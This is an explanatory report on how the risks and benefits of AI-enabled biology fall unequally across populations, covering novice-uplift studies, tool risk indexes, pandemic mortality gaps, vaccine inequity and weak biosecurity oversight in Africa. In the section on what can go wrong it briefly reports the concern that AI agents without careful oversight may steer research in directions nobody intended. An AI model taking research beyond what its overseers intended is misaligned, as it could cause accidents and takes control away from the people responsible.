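# Unequal risks of AI-enabled biology and the inclusion of affected populations in its governance

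## What is AI-enabled biology, and what does it mean for its risks to be unequal?

AI-enabled biology is biological research, design or production in which artificial intelligence does a substantial part of the work. Scientists use it to predict the shapes of proteins, read genomes, design molecules and plan experiments, and in some laboratories AI also directs the robots that carry out the experiments. It could bring new medicines and earlier warning of epidemics, but it also carries dangers, and both the benefits and the dangers are unevenly distributed among the world's people. New medicines help only the people who can get them, and an outbreak that one country's hospitals can cope with may overwhelm another's.

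### What the models do for biologists

Two kinds of AI model matter here. One is the biological AI model, which developers train mainly on biological data, such as protein or genome sequences, to make predictions or designs. A protein is a chain of small units whose order largely determines how it folds and what it does in a cell. One biological AI model, ESM3, generated the sequence for a new green fluorescent protein, a type of glowing molecule that laboratories use to make parts of a cell visible. The protein worked, although its sequence was only 58% identical to that of the closest known fluorescent protein. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) cites an estimate that evolution would need hundreds of millions of years to produce a difference that large.

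A general-purpose model, such as the one behind a chatbot, is trained on broad data and can handle many subjects, including biology. It can explain a method, write code to analyse results, or suggest why an experiment failed. CRISPR-GPT, a system built on this type of model, helps plan gene editing (making a chosen change in a cell's DNA). Chan and colleagues report that junior researchers who used it carried out successful editing experiments.

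The line between general-purpose models and specialised biological models is blurring. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) describes an AI agent as a general-purpose model with planning, memory and the use of outside software added. That software can include a biological AI model, so someone who could never have run the biological model on their own can use it by typing a request in ordinary language. It is unclear how much this widens access in practice. There is little research on it, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a broad review of the evidence on AI risks.

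### What can go wrong

Deliberate misuse, in which somebody sets out to hurt people with a biological agent, gets most of the attention. Biosecurity is the prevention of theft and deliberate misuse of biological material, knowledge or tools. Preventing accidents with biological material, such as an infection picked up during legitimate laboratory work, is called biosafety. NTI's *Statement on Biosecurity Risks*, which several dozen scientists and policy specialists signed, warns that advances in AI raise the risk of both misuse and accidents, and that the worst cases could affect populations around the world. It adds a newer concern about accidents, that AI agents without careful oversight may take research in directions nobody intended.

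AI-enabled biology can also cause ordinary harms that don't involve an outbreak. A diagnostic tool may work badly for people who differ from those in its training data. A farmer may lose their livelihood when a factory starts brewing a substance that used to come from their crop. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists medical misdiagnoses and inaccurate and biased medical information among the documented harms of general-purpose AI, and notes that systems often perform worse in settings unlike the ones they were built for. Its figures on livelihoods cover only general-purpose AI across the whole economy. About 60% of jobs in advanced economies and 40% in emerging ones involve tasks that AI could take over or assist, though this doesn't mean those jobs will disappear. AI use also varies widely, from over half the population in Singapore and the United Arab Emirates to under 10% in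 many lower-income economies.

Ordinary harms are frequent and mostly small, while a pandemic would be rare and enormous. That difference will matter for the arithmetic below.

### How strong is the evidence on misuse?

On written tests, AI models now do better than specialists. OpenAI's o3, a 2025 model that newer ones have long since overtaken, outperformed 94% of experts at troubleshooting problems in virology laboratories. The raw scores behind such results are modest. Chan and colleagues report that the leading model in that test answered 43.8% of the questions correctly, while virologists working within their own specialities answered 22.1%.

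How well test scores predict real danger is much less certain. Researchers use harmless stand-ins for weapons work because a study that measured AI's help with the real thing could break the law or an arms treaty, and its results might be dangerous to publish. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic released models with extra safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would help novices with such work, though neither company had definitive evidence that they would.

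Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran the largest public trial of this kind in a physical laboratory. They randomly assigned 153 people with almost no laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading AI models over eight weeks of lab work. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core tasks, as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

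That result is weak evidence because the trial was small. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%, and with only nine finishers in total, the trial had roughly a one-in-three chance of detecting even a doubling of the odds. The AI group also got further, with more people completing 21 of the 22 tracked steps. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 (a slight hindrance) to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

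The results differ for biology tasks done at a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate on difficult problems as those with only the internet. They also outscored experts on three of the four tests that experts had taken. The groups were small (10 people without a science background and 47 with one). The models often did even better alone, so the novices were not getting the most out of them.

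Taken together, the two studies probably indicate that AI provides knowledge much more readily than practical skill. Chan and colleagues also lean towards this interpretation, though they warn against comparing effect sizes from such different experiments. They add that, as of their September 2026 review, no published study had shown AI designing a new human pathogen from start to finish, with experiments confirming the result.

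Researchers disagree about how long practical skill will remain a barrier. Lalitha Sundaram, who works on biological risk at the University of Cambridge, stresses that designs need repeated testing in the physical world and that a list of instructions is unlikely to be enough. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, hold that models can already guide a motivated user. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) acknowledges that researchers also disagree about how far biological AI models such as ESM3, which produced the glowing protein, contribute to harm.

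Better tests would help, because many current ones measure whether AI helps novices and so reveal little about what it does for experts, as *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) observes. Test results also go out of date quickly. At a meeting that informed the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026), one participant remarked that the research shaping policy in 2025 had been published in 2024 and had tested models made in 2022. The two novice studies have the same weakness, since they used models from mid-2025, and a null result for those models offers little reassurance about current ones.

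Another approach is to examine the tools themselves. RAND, an American research institute, and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British one, built a Global Risk Index of AI-enabled biological tools and assessed 57 leading ones in detail. They marked 13 "Red", meaning high concern, and 15 "Amber", meaning worth a closer look, according to RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools*. Eight of the 13 Red tools (61.5%) were fully open source, so anyone could download them.

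RAND's *Global Risk Index* (Zakaria, 2026) drew on a wider survey that found more than 1,100 tools from 76 countries. The 57 leading tools came from 24 countries. Nobody can recall an open tool after its release, so a decision made in one of those 24 countries can change the danger in all the others. The index grades what a tool can do and how easily people can get it, but it does not estimate how likely anyone is to use it for harm.

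### Counting harm group by group

None of this evidence yields a yearly probability of disaster. It still helps to see where such a number would go. For any group of people, expected harm has three factors:

*expected harm per person = chance of the event × share of the group exposed × damage per exposed person*

Multiplying the result by the size of the group gives the total. The tests and indexes above bear only on the first factor, and a pathogen that spreads easily may make that factor, and perhaps the second, similar in many places. The third can still differ a great deal. It depends on vulnerability, meaning how badly the exposure hurts a person who is older, already ill or poorly fed. It also depends on response capacity, which includes oxygen, nurses, working laboratories and treatments that arrive in time. (A quick response also reduces the number of people exposed. The example below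 leaves that out to keep the sums simple.)

Two hypothetical regions have equal populations. In each, AI-enabled biology adds a 1% yearly chance of an outbreak that would infect half the population. The outbreak would kill 0.5% of those infected in Region A and 1% in Region B, where medical care is worse. AI also leads to new medicines, which save 100 lives per million people each year in Region A but only 10 in Region B, where few people can get them.

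| Per year | Region A | Region B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of outbreak | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Share infected | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Deaths among the infected | 0.5% | 1% | 0.75% |
| Expected deaths per million | 25 | 50 | 37.5 |
| Lives saved per million | 100 | 10 | 55 |
| Net lives per million | +75 | −40 | +17.5 |

For Region A, the expected deaths are 0.01 × 0.5 × 0.005, or 25 in a million. Region B's fatality rate is twice as high, so its expected deaths are 50 in a million. On average the technology saves 17.5 lives per million each year, and an adviser who saw only the last column would recommend it. People in Region B would be right to object, because on these figures it causes them a net loss of 40 lives per million each year. The average doesn't show this loss because Region A's gain is larger.

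The 1% yearly chance is invented, and given the state of the evidence it is the figure most open to argument. If it varies while the other figures stay fixed, Region B breaks even at 0.2% and Region A at 4%. Between those values, Region A gains and Region B loses, and the average is positive up to nearly 1.5%. Two people could therefore agree on every fact about misuse and still want opposite policies because they live in different regions.

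Averaging over years also hides how the losses are concentrated in outbreak years. In most years there is no outbreak, and both regions see a net benefit. In an outbreak year, Region A loses 2,500 people per million, as many as its new medicines save in 25 years, while Region B loses 5,000 per million, as many as its new medicines save in 500 years.

The example also suggests remedies that have little to do with the AI. In Region B, lives saved would equal lives lost if better care cut the death rate among infected people from 1% to 0.2%, or if the new medicines saved 50 lives per million instead of 10. Region B's net loss comes from weak hospitals and poor access to medicine as much as from the outbreak.

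Real groups do not divide so neatly. The same calculation applies within a country, between city and countryside or between rich and poor, and a national average can hide a group that is worse off, just as a global one can. It also applies to ordinary harms, where the chance of the event is close to 100%, the damage to each person is usually small, and the harm to a group depends mostly on the share of its people who are exposed.

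### Fair shares and fair decisions

The table shows who gains and who loses, which is a matter of distributive justice, or fairness in how benefits and burdens are shared. Procedural justice is fairness in how decisions are made and who takes part in them. *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Tallberg, Erman and colleagues, 2023) makes much the same distinction and proposes judging global AI rules both by the process that produces them and by their effects.

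Either the distribution of risk or the procedure for deciding on it can become fairer without the other. Region A's government might pay for Region B's hospitals and medicines without asking anyone there what they wanted, which would improve the distribution but not the procedure. Or the people of Region B might learn all the figures, debate them freely and vote to accept the risk in the hope of better medicines later. They would still be worse off by 40 lives per million, even though the decision was fair.

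The discussion below covers the distribution of gains and losses first, then the procedure for making decisions. A fair procedure has to include the affected population, meaning the people whose health, livelihood or rights a decision about AI-enabled biology could change, and it is hard to identify them before working out who gains and who loses.

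## Who would suffer most in an outbreak made possible by AI?

Nobody has recorded an outbreak that AI made possible. Scientists have used AI to write complete genomes for bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria, and some of those designs worked in the laboratory. But the vaccine alliance Gavi points out in *AI-designed viruses are a test of whether biosecurity can keep pace* (2026) that a digital design is still several steps away from a real threat.

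Evidence on who would suffer most has to come from past pandemics. It shows how much groups facing the same virus have differed in the share of people exposed and the harm to each person exposed, but it can't be used to estimate the chance of an AI-enabled outbreak. Poorer people have generally died at higher rates than richer people of the same age. Which countries would lose the most people is harder to predict, because that depends heavily on whether the pathogen kills mainly the old or the young.

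### The 1918 influenza, moved to 2004

The influenza pandemic that began in 1918 killed perhaps 50 to 100 million people. Murray, Lopez and colleagues (2006), in *Estimation of potential global pandemic influenza mortality*, estimated how many people a similar pandemic would have killed in 2004. They used records from places that recorded deaths well during the 1918 pandemic to calculate excess deaths, meaning deaths above the number normally expected. They then worked out how excess deaths varied with average income and used that relationship to predict deaths at 2004 incomes.

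*Study: 1918-like pandemic now would kill 62 million* (CIDRAP News, University of Minnesota, 2006) describes death records from the 1918 pandemic covering 27 countries, 24 US states and nine Indian provinces. Wisconsin lost 0.25% of its population, while India's Central Provinces and Berar lost 7.8%, about 31 times as much. Income explained around half of the variation in mortality between places. A 10% higher income was associated with 9% to 10% lower mortality, so places with twice the income had roughly half the death rate.

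On that basis, Murray and colleagues projected 62 million deaths, with a likely range of 51 to 81 million, and put 96% of them in the developing world. Developing countries had somewhat more than four-fifths of the world's population in 2004, so they would have had a similar share of the deaths even if death rates had been equal everywhere. The 96% share implies that the risk to each person there was roughly four to six times as high as in rich countries.

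The projection depends heavily on the assumption that modern wealth protects people as well as the 1918 relationship suggests. It gives 297,000 deaths for the United States, while the US government estimated 1.9 million for a pandemic of that severity. If every rich country's figure were too low by the same factor, the developing world's share of deaths would fall from 96% to about 79%, close to its share of the population. That is a harsh test because it removes the benefit of higher incomes only from rich countries. Still, Neil Ferguson, an epidemiologist at Imperial College London, also thought the projection for rich countries might be too optimistic. He added that nobody knew how influenza would affect the 35 million people then living with HIV, a virus that didn't exist in 1918.

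Recorded death rates from the 1918 influenza pandemic differed widely between countries. *The 1918 influenza pandemic in Montevideo* cites rates of about 0.2% of the population in Denmark and 4.0% to 5.8% in Kenya, though it cautions that researchers used different methods in different countries.

### COVID-19 and the advantage of being young

COVID-19 looks quite different at first. The World Health Organization (WHO) estimates in *World health statistics 2026* (2026) that the pandemic led to 22.1 million excess deaths from 2020 to 2023, about three times the 7.0 million COVID-19 deaths that countries reported. Earlier WHO estimates, published in *The WHO estimates of excess mortality associated with the COVID-19 pandemic* (Msemburi, Karlinsky and colleagues, 2022), compare excess deaths in 2020 and 2021 with the number of deaths each region would normally have had.

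| WHO region | Share of the world's excess deaths, 2020–2023 | Excess over expected deaths, 2020–2021 |
|---|---|---|
| South-East Asia (includes India) | 27% | 22% |
| Americas | about 20% | 22% |
| Europe | about 20% | 17% |
| Western Pacific (includes China) | about 20% | 0% |
| Eastern Mediterranean | about 7% | 12% |
| Africa | about 7% | 8% |

(The Western Pacific's zero reflects strict containment in several countries, where deaths rose in 2022 as restrictions eased.)

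Africa ranks near the bottom on both measures. In WHO's breakdown by income, low-income countries account for only 4% of the excess deaths, high-income countries for nearly 24%, and middle-income countries for almost three quarters. Between 2019 and 2021, life expectancy fell by about one year in low-income countries and by nearly two years in middle- and high-income countries.

Age explains a good part of this. COVID-19 was far more dangerous to old people than to young ones, and poorer countries have younger populations. In *Assessing the burden of COVID-19 in developing countries*, Levin, Owusu-Boaitey and colleagues (2022) tried to separate the effect of age from everything else. They gathered surveys that had tested representative samples for antibodies, which reveal past infections, including unrecorded ones. After correcting for test errors, they compared infections in each age group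 with deaths shortly afterwards to estimate the infection fatality rate, the share of infected people who die.

Levin and colleagues found that, at any given age, a person infected with Covid in a developing country was about twice as likely to die as one in a rich country. Quartz's *Covid was twice as deadly in poor countries* reports that the study covered 25 developing countries and that the ratio was about 1.7 among people aged 60 or more and higher among the young. But the study also found that the fatality rate for the whole population was similar in the two groups of countries.

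A made-up example shows how both findings can be true. Suppose the virus infects the same share of every age group:

| | Richer country | Poorer country |
|---|---|---|
| Share of people over 60 | 25% | 10% |
| Deaths among infected people over 60 | 1% | 2% |
| Deaths among infected people aged 60 or under | 0.05% | 0.1% |
| Deaths among all infected people | 0.29% | 0.29% |

For the richer country, the last row is 0.25 × 1% plus 0.75 × 0.05%. For the poorer one, it is 0.10 × 2% plus 0.90 × 0.1%. A person in the poorer country faces twice the risk of death of someone in the same age group in the richer one, but the two national death rates are about the same because the poorer country has fewer old people. Anyone who looked only at national totals would miss the difference. Similarly, when WHO adjusts its own data for age, mortality in low- and lower middle-income countries looks considerably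 worse than the raw rates suggest, and Europe's looks better.

Missing death records are the other problem. More than 90% of high-income countries had usable data on total deaths throughout the pandemic, but no low-income country did. For 2020 and 2021, Msemburi and colleagues had monthly national figures from only six of the 47 countries in WHO's African region, so the estimates for most of the others come from a statistical model. In an earlier version of Levin and colleagues' study, developing countries with satisfactory death reporting had a median infection fatality rate of 0.5%, compared with 0.05% in the rest. Unrecorded deaths probably account for a lot of that tenfold difference, though age might account for some of it. In Zambia, researchers who tested bodies after death found that the national registry had recorded only one in ten of the people who had died with both COVID-19 symptoms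 and a positive test.

Undercounting doesn't fully explain Africa's low toll, however. Antibody surveys in Sierra Leone indicated that 84% of people had caught the virus by April 2022, before vaccination was widespread. Yet *High SARS-CoV-2 seroincidence but low excess COVID mortality in Sierra Leone* found few excess deaths, mostly among older people. *Global age-sex-specific mortality, life expectancy, and population estimates* estimates that excess death rates in 2020 and 2021 were highest in a group made up of central Europe, eastern Europe and central Asia (270 per 100,000 people), followed by Latin America and the Caribbean (199). The rate in high-income countries was 90. The countries worst placed in this pandemic may have been middle-income ones with populations old enough to be vulnerable and health systems that couldn't protect them.

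### Differences within countries

Death rates can also differ between people who live close to each other, which national figures don't show. In the United States, Black, Hispanic and Native American people died of COVID-19 at higher rates than white people of the same age. In New Zealand, the 1918 influenza killed Māori at several times the rate of people of European descent. Crowded homes, existing illness and distance from a hospital can make death rates differ between neighbourhoods as well as between countries.

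Living in a wealthy city does not guarantee safety. Rickards and Kilpatrick (2023), in *Age-specific SARS-CoV-2 infection fatality rates*, found that New York City's infection fatality rate among people under 65 in spring 2020 was higher than in most of the other populations they compared, which included England, Stockholm, Geneva, Mexico and Brazil. The study links fatality at a given age to both income and income inequality, which is consistent with New York's high rate, since the city is rich but has many poor residents. Early hospital overload may also have contributed.

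Some differences have little to do with money. In 2021, the age-adjusted excess death rate was roughly 50% higher among men than women. WHO suggests that immune responses, existing illness, exposure at work and reluctance to seek care may all have contributed. People aged 65 and over accounted for 65% of the excess deaths.

These comparisons are easiest in countries that keep good records. Where a government doesn't register most deaths, nobody can say which ethnic group or district suffered most, and the people at greatest risk may be missing from the statistics.

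### Why poorer people died more often

Part of the disadvantage is a higher chance of being infected. Surveys in rich countries during 2020 generally found that fewer than 10% of people had caught the virus, and that older people had caught it much less often than younger ones. In most of the developing countries that Levin and colleagues studied, infection was more common, and about as common among older adults as among everybody else. It is hard to shield a grandmother who shares a room with her grandchildren, or to work from home as a street trader. The higher chance of infection multiplies the effect of the other disadvantages. If older people in one place are twice as likely as those in another to catch a virus, and twice as likely to die once infected, they die at four times the rate.

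Poor nutrition and existing illness make an infection more dangerous. Hospital technology can't explain much of the 31-fold gap in the 1918 records, because doctors at the time could do little against influenza. Murray and colleagues attribute most of the link with income to nutrition, other diseases, conditions in poor communities and basic supportive care.

By 2020, hospitals could do much more, so unequal access to them mattered more. In *Predicted COVID-19 fatality rates based on age, sex, comorbidities*, Ghisolfi, Almås and colleagues (2020) calculated the fatality rate each region would have, given its mix of age, sex and existing illness, if its patients did as well as patients in rich countries. The rate was 0.11% for western sub-Saharan Africa and 1.07% for the high-income countries of Asia and the Pacific. They warned that the figures for poorer regions were minimums, since those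 regions didn't have rich countries' health systems. The higher age-specific rates that Levin and colleagues later found give this some support, although undiagnosed illness could explain part of the excess, and the antibody surveys can't distinguish its effect from that of poor care.

### Late vaccines

*Global impact of the first year of COVID-19 vaccination* (Watson, Barnsley and colleagues, 2022) estimated that vaccines prevented 14.4 million COVID-19 deaths in 185 countries within a year. But by the end of 2021, about 75% of people in high-income countries had received two doses, compared with less than 2% in many low-income countries.

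Moore, Hill and colleagues (2022), in *Retrospectively modeling the effects of increased global vaccine sharing*, simulated what would have happened if countries had shared the same total supply of COVID-19 vaccines more fairly. They first reproduced the actual course of infections and deaths in 152 countries, then changed who got the doses. They estimated that if every country had been able to vaccinate the same proportion of its people from the start, there would have been 1.3 million (13.3%) fewer deaths by the end of 2021. Deaths would have fallen by 39% in low-income countries and 24.7% in lower middle-income ones.

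Deaths would also have risen by 22% in high-income countries if people there had behaved as they actually did. This conflicts with the study's message that distributing vaccines by need benefits everyone. Giving doses to the world's oldest people first would have reduced the conflict, but deaths would still have risen by 16% in high-income countries while falling by 30% in low-income ones.

The "everyone benefits" claim comes from another version of the simulation, in which countries that gave doses away kept restrictions in place for longer. In that version, worldwide deaths fell from 133 to 84 per 100,000 people. Much of that improvement arises because the model assumes that more infections produce more variants, and that the highly infectious Delta variant never appears if fewer than about 35% of the world's people catch the virus. Real viruses may not follow such a simple rule. The finding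 that sharing has to come early is easier to trust, because a vaccine that arrives after most people have been infected can prevent fewer deaths.

Larger reductions in deaths would have required more doses as well as fairer sharing. *Estimating the impact of COVID-19 vaccine inequities* modelled 20 low- and lower middle-income countries and found that vaccinating people as fast as selected rich countries did might have prevented 54% to 94% of their deaths, depending on the country. If they had received no more doses than they did, but as early as rich countries, the reduction would have been 6% to 50%.

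Both studies probably overstate what supply alone can do. A dose saves nobody if a clinic has no staff to give it or people refuse it, and Moore and colleagues acknowledge that they modelled only limits on supply. The WHO Pandemic Agreement, which countries approved in 2025, includes commitments on fairer access, but it won't be clear whether they work until the next vaccine shortage.

### Would an engineered outbreak follow the same pattern?

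An attacker can choose where to release a biological agent. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) treats the misuse of AI-enabled biology largely as a danger to the United States and its allies. A group that hated a rich country might well attack one of its cities. If the agent didn't spread from person to person, most of the deaths would occur there, and past pandemics would be a poor guide to who suffered.

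Where an outbreak of a contagious agent starts matters less as time passes. In 2020, COVID-19 death rates were highest in the Americas and Europe, and South-East Asia had its most severe wave in 2021. An outbreak that began in a rich city might give poorer countries a few months' warning. Whether the warning helped would depend on what those countries could do in that time, and many of them were still waiting for vaccines in 2021.

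A designed agent might also kill different people than a natural one would. Their young populations protected poor countries from COVID-19, but would not have protected them in 1918, when influenza killed many young adults. In Murray and colleagues' projection, people under 45 account for 86% of the deaths, according to NEJM Clinician, a digest of medical research. The two imaginary countries in the table above had equal death rates only because the virus spared the young. If it killed 0.3% of infected people of every age in the richer country and 0.6% in the poorer one, the poorer country's death rate would be twice as high.

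Greater severity could instead shrink the relative gap in fatality rates between rich and poor countries. If a disease killed 60% of the people it infected in a rich country, the rate elsewhere could be at most about 1.7 times as high (100/60). Good hospitals matter most when a disease is dangerous but treatable. With a nearly untreatable disease, the differences between groups would come mainly from who caught it, and perhaps from who got a vaccine first.

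Michael Osterholm, an epidemiologist at the University of Minnesota, argued in response to Murray and colleagues that rich countries are vulnerable too. Their economies rely on just-in-time deliveries, their hospitals have almost no spare beds, and much of their medicine comes from abroad. He thought people used to growing their own food might cope better with shortages. COVID-19 bore out at least part of his warning. The United States came first in the 2019 Global Health Security Index, a ranking of how prepared countries are for epidemics, and then had an estimated 932,000 excess deaths in two years.

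So it isn't safe to assume that 96% of deaths would fall in developing countries, or that Africa would again have one of the lowest tolls. It is safer to expect the disadvantage at a given age and level of exposure to recur, because it appeared in two pandemics a century apart, caused by unrelated viruses, and its main causes are living conditions and health services that an attacker doesn't control. Poorer countries would probably wait longer for vaccines again too, since no country would have a vaccine against a new agent at first and the richest buyers would be best placed to order one. Think Global Health, a health policy website, similarly argues that an engineered threat could do the most damage in fragile states, even if it begins elsewhere, because of their weak clinics, conflict and poor surveillance.

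### Cuts to health aid

Funding cuts have also affected response capacity since COVID-19. WHO estimates that foreign aid for health was 30% to 40% lower in 2025 than in 2023, and warns that sudden cuts could disrupt essential services and reduce access to medicines and vaccines. WHO itself lost funding from the United States, which had provided about a fifth of its resources. In 2025, Think Global Health put WHO's shortfall at $2.5 billion and reported that WHO was cutting staff and delaying disease surveillance.

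The US administration's 2026 budget request to Congress would have cut the country's direct spending on health abroad by 62%. It also requested $328 million to modernise disease surveillance, an increase of $30 million, and proposed a "Biothreat Radar" to detect new pathogens within 24 hours. The request favoured protection at home over help for health systems elsewhere, and domestic surveillance would do little for a district in another country where the only clinic had closed.

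WHO's figures on excess deaths stop in 2023, when many countries had more outside help than they have now. The effect of the cuts on a future outbreak is unknown, but even modest damage to detection and care would compound. In the hypothetical Region B described earlier, 50 deaths per million people are expected each year. If slower detection raised the share of people infected from 50% to 60%, and weaker care raised the fatality rate from 1% to 1.2%, expected deaths would rise by 44%, to 72 per million, even if the technology and the chance of misuse stayed the same.

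## Where is oversight of AI-enabled biology weakest?

Oversight of dangerous biological work consists of the laws, reviews and inspections that should make an outbreak less likely. On paper, it is weakest in low- and middle-income countries, and Africa is the best-documented case. But most rich countries also have large gaps, and they have more of the laboratories and AI developers whose work needs overseeing.

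### African rules for a physical world

*Governing synthetic biology and artificial intelligence (AI) convergence* (Masisi, Amougou and colleagues, 2026) examines how African institutions oversee the use of AI in synthetic biology, the engineering of new biological parts and organisms. The review draws on research papers, laws, national policies and the plans of continental bodies, all chosen for their relevance (purposive selection). This method suits a search for recurring gaps, but it can't show how common a gap is across Africa's 54 countries. The review covers what the documents require, which may differ from what inspectors do, and it doesn't systematically compare Africa with other continents.

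Masisi and colleagues focus on four "structural exposure points", lasting features of how a country governs that make technology likely to outpace oversight.

Oversight is weak where responsibility is split among government bodies. An environment ministry may handle biosafety while a defence ministry handles biosecurity, a communications authority handles cybersecurity and an innovation ministry handles AI. If an intruder altered the genetic designs on a laboratory's computers, the cybersecurity agency might learn of it without the biosafety agency finding out.

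Oversight capacity also varies between countries. Some countries have systems that meet international standards, while others are still drafting policies. Inspectors are scarce, and many laboratories rely on part-time or informally trained staff for safety.

Relying on foreign technology makes oversight harder still. African researchers often use computing services hosted abroad and buy DNA from foreign companies, which set their own rules for checking orders. A scientist might design a sequence in one country, order the DNA from another and test it in a third, and no single regulator would see the whole project.

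Biosafety bodies know little about AI. Their members know about pathogens, containment and waste, while officials who work on AI mostly deal with privacy and bias. None of the rules that Masisi and colleagues reviewed requires scientists to tell a biosafety committee that AI helped design an experiment.

They found similar gaps at four continental bodies:

| Body | What its framework covers | What is missing |
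|---|---|---|
| Africa CDC, the African Union's public health agency | Certification in laboratory engineering and safety | Certified training in auditing AI design tools or screening genetic sequences |
| African Society for Laboratory Medicine | Audits of physical laboratories | Audits of biological design done on cloud computers |
| African Biosafety Network | Traditional laboratory safety levels | Adequate measures against the digital spread of risky designs |
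| AUDA-NEPAD, the African Union's development agency | A continental plan for AI, 2025–2030 | Biosecurity guidance on screening sequences, and oversight of genetic data that crosses borders |

Some of these entries deserve caution. Few people would expect a society for laboratory medicine to audit cloud computing, and the Africa CDC entry cites a paper about AI investment in African economies.

Ethiopia's biosafety law covers the import, export, transit, contained use and release of modified organisms, so it applies only once there is an organism to regulate. South Africa's law provides no way to assess a genetic design before somebody makes the DNA. Nigeria went further in 2019 by extending its biosafety agency's powers to gene editing and synthetic biology.

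Masisi and colleagues would add a question about AI to existing application forms, give closer review to projects that combine dangerous pathogens with powerful design tools, and train the reviewers. They don't recommend new regulators. Adding the question would cost very little, but it would help only if someone on the committee could judge the answers.

### AI strategies that leave out biology

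Of 141 Global South countries, 27% (about 38) had a national AI strategy, and none of those strategies addressed biosecurity, according to *Risky Business*, a summary by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit organisation. The summary is undated, but it names the February 2025 AI Action Summit in Paris as a forum that countries could use, so the count probably dates from 2024 or the first weeks of 2025.

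The 27% figure is probably out of date. According to the EU-Africa Chamber's *Artificial intelligence (AI) is Advancing Faster Than Governments Can Protect People*, the second Global Index on Responsible AI, which covers 135 countries up to September 2025, found that more governments were adopting AI strategies and laws, but many couldn't enforce them.

The finding on biosecurity seems to have stayed more accurate, at least in Africa. Masisi and colleagues found no provisions on AI-assisted pathogen design in Nigeria's 2024 strategy. Kenya's strategy for 2025–2030 concentrates on software and digital business. Ethiopia's policy also leaves out AI-enabled biological research, as did South Africa's draft, which the government withdrew after concerns about the integrity of its supporting evidence. *Convergence of Biotechnologies and Artificial Intelligence* (2025), from RSIS, a Singaporean school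 of international studies, also describes major gaps in oversight in Southeast Asia and calls for more regional cooperation.

If a country's AI strategy doesn't mention biological risks, that alone is weak evidence of danger. These strategies are mostly about jobs, investment and public services. A country could instead control risky experiments through its health or biosafety laws, though the African biosafety laws described above don't adequately do this. Governments may also have more urgent problems, such as cholera. In late 2025, Africa CDC reported the continent's worst surge in cases for 25 years.

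### What the Global Health Security Index measures

The Global Health Security Index rates 195 countries from 0 to 100 on their capacity to prevent, detect and respond to biological threats. Its researchers use public documents to answer a fixed list of questions, such as whether a country has a biosafety law or an agency to enforce it. In 2021 the average overall score was 38.9, and 178 countries scored below 50 for biosecurity, according to NTI, which leads the project.

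The index also covers dual-use research, which is legitimate work that someone could use to cause harm. In 2021, 94% of countries had no oversight measures for it, according to the GHS Index's *Tracking Progress and Building Resilience* (2026). No African country had any. But only about 12 countries worldwide did, and there are several dozen high-income countries, so most of those must have lacked such measures too.

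*Tracking Progress*, an African edition of the index, uses data collected between June 2025 and January 2026. African countries' average scores are 18.2 for biosafety, 14.9 for biosecurity and 1.85 for dual-use research. Six countries now have an agency responsible for dual-use oversight, but none has a law that requires it. At least seven have active markets in made-to-order DNA, and none requires companies to screen the orders.

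Scores have been rising, however. The average overall score rose from 32.4 in 2021 to 41.5, and South Africa's biosecurity score rose from 6 to 54. But laboratories are improving faster than the rules for them, and the GHS Index warns that its data may not fully reflect recent aid cuts.

The index counts only 12 African countries with an agency responsible for biosafety, up from one in 2021, while Masisi and colleagues describe long-established national biosafety authorities in several countries. This apparent disagreement probably arises because "biosafety" has two meanings. Many African biosafety laws grew out of the Cartagena Protocol, a treaty on genetically modified organisms, and deal largely with matters such as field trials and imports. The index assesses rules on laboratory safety, and a country can have a biosafety authority without having anyone in charge of preventing laboratory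 accidents.

Critics of the GHS Index argue that its scores predicted COVID-19 outcomes poorly. The United States, for example, ranked first in 2019 and then suffered heavy losses. The GHS Index reports that most countries with high scores had lower death rates than those with low scores, and that scores measure capacity, while political leadership and public trust affect whether a country uses that capacity well. Simple comparisons can also understate how well the scores predicted outcomes, because high-scoring countries tend to have older populations and to record more of their deaths. Still, if politics and trust matter so much, a high score is only limited evidence that a country will respond well.

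That dispute matters less for the dual-use finding, which is based on whether certain laws, agencies and assessments exist. But the finding doesn't show whether the laws are enforced, or whether laboratories work carefully without them. It may also make a government that publishes little look worse than it is.

### More laboratories and more accidents

*A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance*, published in August 2026 by the AI policy research organisation GovAI, argues that accidents have received too little attention because of the focus on deliberate misuse. Accidents have long occurred in both legitimate research and illegal weapons programmes. AI makes advanced work easier and draws in more people, so the number of accidents may rise even if nobody intends harm.

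GovAI is particularly concerned about what it calls "gray zone" actors. These include under-resourced laboratories, hobbyists and newcomers who handle dangerous material outside or at the margins of the usual safety rules, with harmless or unclear intentions.

Suppose 100 established laboratories each have a 1% yearly chance of a serious accident, which makes one expected accident a year. AI then helps 50 new laboratories start similar work, and each has a 5% chance because its staff have little training. The expected number rises to 3.5 a year. The new laboratories are a third of the total but account for 71% of the expected accidents. If training brought their risk down to 1%, the expected number would be 1.5.

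Nobody has measured the real increase, but some evidence supports the link with training. *Biorisk Management in High-Containment Laboratories* (Garbuglia, Zulian and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of 309 laboratory incidents between 2000 and 2021, of which 69.3% involved procedural errors by staff. KeAi's *Adherence to biosafety and biosecurity protocols*, an assessment of biomedical and veterinary laboratories in Benin, calls for regular training, more safety equipment and full-time biosafety specialists. Because most of the 309 incidents involved procedural errors, software that catches mistakes or robots that handle samples might also make accidents rarer.

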